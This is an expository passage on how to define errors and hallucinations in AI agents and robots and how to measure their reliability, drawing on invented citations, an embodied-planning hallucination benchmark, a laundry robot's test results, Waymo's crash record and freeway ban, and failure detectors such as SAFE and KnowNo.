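The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard adds the requirement that the system itself be able to detect the error. If only an outside observer can compare the system's representations with the world, the mismatch can't guide what the system does or learns. An agent can meet this requirement by predicting the results of its actions. For example, a robot that predicts pressure when it closes its gripper can detect an error if the gripper registers none. The requirement would be too strong as a definition of all error, because someone who dies believing a falsehood was still wrong. It is more plausible as an account of what makes something an error for the system itself.

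The table applies this to four cases. In the second, a robot is told to put a towel on its usual shelf. The usual shelf was the top one in every training home, but this household uses the middle one, and the robot chooses the top.

| Standard | Game agent runs past the moved coin | Robot puts the towel on the top shelf | Infant reaches for A after seeing the toy go into B | Chatbot invents a citation |
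|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Error | Error if the designer meant each household's own shelf | There is no designer | Error if the designer wanted real references |
| Outcome of the task | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| Truth about the world | Running is neither true nor false, but the critic's estimate is wrong | Error only if the robot reports that the towel is on its usual shelf | Error if the reach expresses a belief that the toy is at A | Error |
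| Selected function | Disputable, because going right always led to the coin | Disputable, because the top shelf was always the usual one | Error if the function of reaching is to get things | Depends on whether training favoured likely text or accurate answers |
| Agent's own continued success | Nothing is at stake for the agent | No error | Minor at most | Nothing is at stake for the chatbot |
| Can the system detect it? | Not if it receives no reward signal in use | Yes, if it can see where the other towels are | Yes, the well is empty | Yes, if it can search a catalogue |

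The outcome of the task is the only standard by which all four are errors. Its weakness is that someone has to define the task. The experimenter assumes that the infant's aim is to get the toy, but an infant who simply liked lifting the cover at A would have succeeded by its own standard.

Whether the infant is wrong by the standard of truth depends on what causes the reach, which is a scientific question. If Piaget was right, the infant has a false idea about where the toy is, but if Thelen and colleagues were right, earlier reaches biased this one and the infant need not believe anything false.

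Selected function looks more objective than the designer's intention because it depends on what happened in training, but the same training can support two accounts of the function. Every successful run both went right and reached the coin. One can argue that the function is getting coins, since only the coin triggered the reward, or that training strengthened a habit of running right, which then did what it always had. Philosophers have long had the same dispute about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things whether or not they are flies.

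For living things, the standard of continued success is the best answer to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, since a poisonous berry is bad for the animal however "berry" is defined. They came close to this answer themselves when they suggested that a network would need human needs, desires and emotions, and a body that can be injured, to share people's sense of what is appropriate. But the standard is little help with present machines. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. If the standard were only maintaining the battery, mishandling a towel would not in itself count as an error, so the robot's owner would still judge it by the outcome of the task.

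### Invented citations

When a chatbot invents a citation, it supplies a suitable title, an author who might have written on the subject, a journal that might have published it and a made-up identifier. People usually call this a hallucination, but Cao argues that it is extrapolation working as designed. Cao asks "what exactly is not working, and for whom?", since the same ability also produces new poems, which people admire.

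The comparison with poetry shows that how an output arises doesn't settle whether it is an error. But "working as designed" is true only if the design was just to produce likely text. Developers also train chatbots to give useful answers, and a reference that leads to no source isn't useful. Wiener, too, judged extrapolation by its results rather than by whether the machinery ran properly. In a passage that Cao quotes, he judges a method by how likely its answer is to be "correct within certain bounds", and in his own tests he counted hits.

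Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, looks for the standard in the thing that an output is about. He was writing about science, where an output counts as a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

- It misrepresents its target, given how people normally interpret outputs of that kind.
- It is unintended, unlike a simplification that a scientist makes on purpose.
- The misrepresentation comes from the model's own generating process and not from its training data or the user's input.

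Readers of a scientific paper assume that each entry in the reference list is a real article, so an invented entry is a misrepresentation, though the same entry in a novel would not be. If a chatbot copies a false reference from a web page, that is an error but not a hallucination. Rathkopf's own example is a website that generates pictures of cats. The pictures misrepresent if they are taken as photographs, because each seems to show a particular cat that doesn't exist. Someone who knows they are generated can still learn from them what cats look like.

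Rathkopf opposes Aithal and colleagues' definition of a hallucination as an output that falls where the real data are very sparse. Under this definition, extrapolation would count as error whenever it is defined as low probability under the data distribution. Some discoveries would also count as hallucinations, since a discovery may be unlike anything in the data. Comparing outputs with the actual chemistry is a better check. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, sometimes gives a neat, compact structure to a part of a protein that has no stable shape. The structure is wrong because the protein doesn't behave that way, even if the structure resembles the training examples.

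Rathkopf's definition depends on both truth and convention, and the convention isn't always settled. Some people read a chatbot's answer as they would an encyclopedia, others as a draft to check. The definition applies clearly to a protein structure because biologists agree on what such a structure is meant to represent. It applies less clearly to a casual list of suggested reading until users and developers agree on how to take it.

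### Whether such errors are inevitable

Bowen Xu (2025) argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that no learner can avoid hallucination altogether. Xu distinguishes two kinds. In false memorisation, a model contradicts facts that were in its training data, and further training can in principle correct this. In false generalisation, the model extends the data in one of several plausible ways, and that way turns out to be wrong. As in Hume's problem of induction, no finite experience can guarantee that the model will always choose correctly if the world is open, meaning that future situations and tasks have no fixed limits.

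A model could avoid false generalisation by answering "I don't know" whenever the answer was not in its data, but Xu thinks this would rule out too many valid inferences. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, for example, should be able to work out twice one. Training a second model to catch the errors wouldn't remove them, because that model would also be given cases unlike its training data.

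Suzuki and colleagues, whom Xu discusses, proved that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The two results don't conflict, because Xu accepts that errors can become negligible when the situations a system meets in use match those in training. He denies only that an open world guarantees such a match. Xu shows that some errors will occur but doesn't estimate how many. His argument also doesn't excuse the invented citation, because a chatbot with access to a library catalogue can check whether an article exists and needn't extrapolate.

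### Plans for objects that aren't there

An agent can act on a hallucination. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen doesn't have one. If its plan includes a dishwasher anyway, the robot might leave the knives in an empty cabinet. The paper defines hallucination in an embodied agent as output that the observed environment doesn't support. In practice, a plan contains a hallucination if it mentions an object that isn't in the scene or puts an object into a state that isn't allowed.

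The researchers tested 12 language models on 2,574 household problems from two simulators. Each model received a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to write the goals the robot should achieve. The researchers introduced four kinds of mismatch between the task and the scene. They mentioned an irrelevant object in the task that was missing from the scene, removed an object that the task needed, replaced the names of objects in the scene with synonyms, or swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of objects in the models' output that counted as hallucinated in VirtualHome, the harder simulator. The best models are now well ahead of all 12.

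| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant object mentioned | Needed object removed | Synonyms in the scene | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Unrelated scenes caused the most hallucination in most models. The right response was to plan nothing, but the models usually tried to complete the task. Telling them afterwards which objects were missing helped only partly, reducing Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate in unrelated scenes from 38.5% to 17.2%.

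The synonym results depend heavily on the standard used. If the scene lists a "pail" and the plan says "bucket", HEAL counts a hallucination. The plan is right about the scene, because the bucket is there, but the task may still fail, since a program that looks up objects by their exact names won't find it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its highest hallucination rate in this test, so it would look much more reliable under a definition that accepted synonyms.

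The definition also treats whatever the agent hasn't observed as absent. This is reasonable in a simulator that supplies a complete list of objects. But in a real home, a robot that expects a refrigerator in a kitchen it hasn't entered is making a sensible extrapolation, which shouldn't be called a hallucination before the robot has looked.

Some of the worst plans contained no hallucination. When instructed to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, a model turned on the shower. Another task was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model's output correctly stated that there was no cat, but the plan was to pick up a pair of trousers.

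## How reliability is measured and how an agent can detect its limits

Reliability is the probability that an agent succeeds over a stated range of situations. Measuring it requires agreement on what counts as an error. Suppose the lemon robot succeeds 99% of the time by day and 60% of the time in the evening. The same robot is then about 95% reliable in a household that does 90% of its cooking by day, and about 64% reliable in one that does 90% in the evening. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the situations it covers and how often each occurs.

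### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14%.

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the robot fails once, the 1% claim takes about 470 trials.

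Long tasks need very reliable steps. A robot with a 99% chance of success at each of 100 independent steps finishes the task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 90% of the time, it needs about 99.9% per step. Real steps are rarely independent. If the robot notices and repairs half of its failed steps, it finishes 61% of the time, but if one error makes later errors more likely, the rate can fall well below 37%.

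All these calculations assume that past and future trials come from the same range of situations. If no situation is more than k times as common in a new range as in the old one, the failure rate can grow at most k-fold. Suppose one lemon in a thousand was slippery in testing, but half are slippery in a particular household. Then k is 500, and even a 1% failure rate in testing guarantees nothing there. A robot that drops every slippery lemon would have a 74% chance of getting through 300 test trials without meeting one. If the tested range contained no slippery lemons at all, no k is large enough, so no number of successes gives a bound.

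### Sunday's laundry robot

The American company Sunday makes a wheeled home robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo folded and stacked garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, in homes that were new to it. If the attempts were independent, this supports a failure rate below 1.7%. The results for particular garments allow much higher rates:

| Garment | Attempts | Failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
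|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 785 | 7 | 1.7% |
| T-shirts | 312 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Shorts | 98 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Leggings | 54 | 2 | 11% |
| Blouses | 19 | 1 | 23% |
| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 0 | 35% |

The figure also depends on what counts as success. Two annotators checked each attempt against rules Sunday had set beforehand and deducted one of five stars for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. About 97% of all attempts produced a fold with at least four stars, but only 73% produced one with five.

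Attempts in the same home share a bed, a room and often the same lighting, so they are not fully independent. For a family deciding whether to buy the robot, the number of homes tested matters more than the number of garments, but Sunday doesn't report how many homes it used. News Anyway reports that the company tested in employees' homes and Airbnbs. Sunday states that it used no data from the test homes for task-specific fine-tuning or for choosing the model, but doesn't mention pretraining.

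周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo then worked for customers in 20 new homes in autumn 2026, handling 1,860 garments over 121 folding tasks, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. Even if Memo worked well in all 20, it could still have trouble in up to 14% of similar homes, by the earlier calculation for 20 trials. The homes also came from a waiting list, so they may not be typical.

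The 99.8% is the share of time Memo worked without help, not a success rate. At the average speed in Sunday's July tests, 1,860 garments take about 72 hours, so Memo had help for roughly nine minutes. Interventions averaged just under three minutes, so there were probably only a few. But according to News Anyway, Sunday planned for remote operators to step in only when customers asked, so a bad fold that nobody complained about would count as time without help. The tasks averaged about 15 garments each, and at a success rate of 99.1% per garment, Memo would finish a load of that size without a failed fold about 87% of the time.

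Sunday proposes a standard for such claims, which it calls a "Solve". A company would have to state how well the robot performs, the scope over which that holds, and the adaptation cost, meaning any extra data, training or human help that each new setting requires. For laundry, Sunday's scope includes crumpled clothes from size XXS to 8XL but excludes socks, bras and underwear. The adaptation cost is zero for each home.

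One of Sunday's experiments shows why the scope matters. A version of the model without pretraining succeeded in 96% of trials in the settings where it had been fine-tuned and in 14% elsewhere. A version trained with all the pretraining data succeeded in 100% of trials in both. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so even the perfect scores are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%. A higher success rate can also come with a much narrower scope. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a robot from the French company Gobano that succeeded 99.5% of the time during an 18-hour shift, but it folded only white towels in a single industrial laundry.

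The standard would make results easier to compare. Readers could see, for example, that Figure's 56% for Helix 2.5 counts whole jobs and Sunday's 99.1% counts single garments. However, the standard sets no minimum success rate for "reliable" and doesn't require a company to measure how far the test homes differ from its training data. Gao and colleagues object that calling a task "unseen" is vague, because a very different kitchen layout requires more generalisation than a new countertop colour. Their program RADAR could help measure such differences if companies let outsiders run it on their data.

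### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a far larger record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 182 crashes, so chance would typically change the 82% figure by no more than about three percentage points.

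The choice of range affects these results more than chance does. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% when one vehicle ran into the back of another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, studied crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, over about 50 million miles from 2021 through 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. Slower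 traffic tends to make crashes less severe.

Neither comparison is much evidence about freeway driving. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and its cars only began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere.

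Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides after similar incidents in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The regulator pointed out that the November incidents came after these corrections.

The low injury rate and the ban are compatible. The November construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't count as injury crashes. Even if such incidents injured people, the average might hardly change. Suppose a car meets a closure once in 100,000 miles and injures someone at one closure in a hundred. That would add 27 crashes over 271 million miles and lower the reduction from 82% to 80%, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of injuring someone is far too high for a road crew to accept. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor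 de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

A better test would count closures instead of miles. Waymo would need about 300 varied closures without a mistake to support an error rate under 1%, and it could stage many of them on a test track. The result would hold for closures like the staged ones.

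### How an agent can notice an unfamiliar case

Testing can't cover every situation, so an agent also needs to detect when a situation is unlike those in which it was tested. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that there were construction signs and flashing lights, and that the car sped up. The car apparently failed to detect a problem that its passenger noticed. Mehta and colleagues list measuring uncertainty among the open problems of robot learning.

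A simple detector computes an embedding of each new case and raises an alarm if the nearest training examples are too far away. Engineers can set the limit so that, for example, 5% of familiar cases cause a false alarm. How well this works depends largely on the embedding. When Gao and colleagues searched for demonstrations that looked different from a test case but needed the same movement, embeddings from models without robot training did much worse than those from robot policies. Training on actions therefore seems to produce embeddings that better reflect which cases need similar movements.

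An input's distance from the training data does not perfectly predict failure, because large changes in an image can be harmless and small ones can require the agent to move differently.

Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. The networks all learn the same answers for familiar cases, but they need not agree elsewhere. They may still agree on a wrong answer because they share an inductive bias. For example, five ReLU networks that learned the cart's stopping distances at low speeds would all underestimate the distance at higher speeds. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when one network plans to go left around the fruit bowl and another plans to go right.

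Failures can also be detected by comparing a single policy's plans over time. Sentinel, which Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether the movements a policy plans now match those it planned a moment ago for the same period, because an erratic policy keeps changing its plan. A policy can also be consistently wrong, so Sentinel uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. The two checks together caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

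SAFE, a detector that Qiao Gu and colleagues published in 2025, reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. They found that this activity differs between successful and failed attempts in ways that are similar across tasks, so a detector trained on some tasks might also work on others. One version works as follows:

1. The researchers record the model's internal activity at every step of many attempts and label each attempt a success or a failure.
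2. A small network turns the activity at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up as the attempt goes on. Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones.
3. Successful attempts that the researchers kept out of training show how high the total normally rises by each moment. The detector raises an alarm when a new attempt goes above that limit.

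Suppose the network outputs 0.05 at each step of a normal attempt, so the total is 2 after 40 steps. The gripper then misses the lemon, and the output jumps to 0.5 per step. If the limit at that stage is 4, the total passes it five steps later and triggers the alarm, possibly before the arm moves the empty gripper to the plate. A person or a recovery program could then take over.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on OpenVLA and two versions of π₀, in simulation and on real robots, including on tasks that SAFE had not been trained on. SAFE gave the best balance between accuracy and speed of detection among the methods they compared. But SAFE also has to extrapolate if a new kind of failure produces activity unlike that of the failures in its training data.

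### A robot that asks for help

A robot that detects its own uncertainty can ask a person what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan the robot's actions and a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The language model's probabilities may be too high or too low, so conformal prediction first checks them against cases with known answers.

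1. The researchers collect N example situations of the kind the robot will face and label the right action in each.
2. For each situation, the language model writes several possible actions as a multiple-choice question, with an extra option for "none of these". It then gives a probability for each option.
3. The researchers give each situation a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
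4. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

With 99 example situations and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. Suppose q is 0.85. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.93, the robot would go ahead.

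The remaining options are guaranteed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 with known scores, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor probabilities lead to longer lists and more questions. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole task by the correct step in which the model is least confident, so the guarantee covers the full sequence.

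However, this guarantee is an average over all situations, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the robot asks in 60% of situations and acts alone in the other 40%. If all the errors occur when it acts alone, a 10% overall error rate means it is wrong in a quarter of those cases. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so it doesn't rule out the robot choosing the plastic bowl and then dropping it.

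The crucial assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new situation could have appeared anywhere among the examples without changing the probability of the whole collection. Moving the robot to a different kind of kitchen can violate this assumption. If the language model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar appliance, only one option may remain, in which case the robot will act without asking.

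Later methods relax this assumption but add other requirements. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to examples that are more common in the new setting. This requires knowing how much more common they are, and the examples must already include every kind of situation that can occur. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the limit after every outcome, so that the robot becomes more cautious after an error and less cautious after a success. With a target of 10% and a typical step size of 0.05, the error rate over 1,000 decisions stays within two percentage points of the target, however the situations change. But the robot must find out after each decision whether the right option was on its list, and it may get the first several cases in a new kitchen wrong. ConformalDAgger (2024), by Michelle Zhao and colleagues,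 uses a related method to help a learning robot decide when to ask its teacher for new demonstrations, even if the teacher answers only some of the time.

### What no detector can guarantee

Some changes don't show in the observations. If a slippery lemon looks exactly like an ordinary one, a detector that uses only images will raise alarms equally often for both. If it gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary lemons, it will catch only 5% of slippery ones. The agent needs another kind of information, such as from touching the lemon, because more images or a larger network can't help.

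Whether a case counts as having low probability also depends on how one describes it, as Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh pointed out in 2020. Suppose a lemon's distance x from the edge of the table varies between 0 and 1 metre, with a probability density of 2x. Lemons near the edge are rare. If the robot records x² instead, every value between 0 and 1 has the same density, so no position stands out as unusual. Both descriptions contain the same information, so even perfect knowledge of the training distribution doesn't determine which cases to call unfamiliar. Real detectors have made errors of this kind. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from.

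Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Learning fails, for example, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but it can succeed under suitable restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs. A detector therefore needs an inductive bias about the inputs it will encounter, just as a policy does.

### The cost of stopping and asking

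A robot could satisfy KnowNo's guarantee by keeping every option and asking about everything, so its success rate needs to be reported alongside how often it asks for help. In 2024, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues reduced unnecessary questions with *Introspective Planning*, in which the language model first consults worked examples of how to reason about ambiguous or unsafe instructions. Conformal prediction could then give the same guarantee with shorter lists of options.

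False alarms become a bigger problem as robots become more reliable. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm on 10% of successes. On Sunday's 785 attempts, it would catch five or six of the seven failures but also interrupt about 78 good folds, or roughly 14 for every failure caught. A family would face one or two false alarms per load of laundry and might soon stop responding to them. If a mistake only means a crooked sleeve, having no detector may be better.

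A robot should ask many more questions when a mistake would be serious. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. Memo can pause over a shirt indefinitely, but a car that stops in a freeway lane becomes a hazard. CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's earlier problems. The car therefore needs somewhere safe to go when it detects a situation it can't handle, such as the shoulder, although in a construction closure the crew may be working there.
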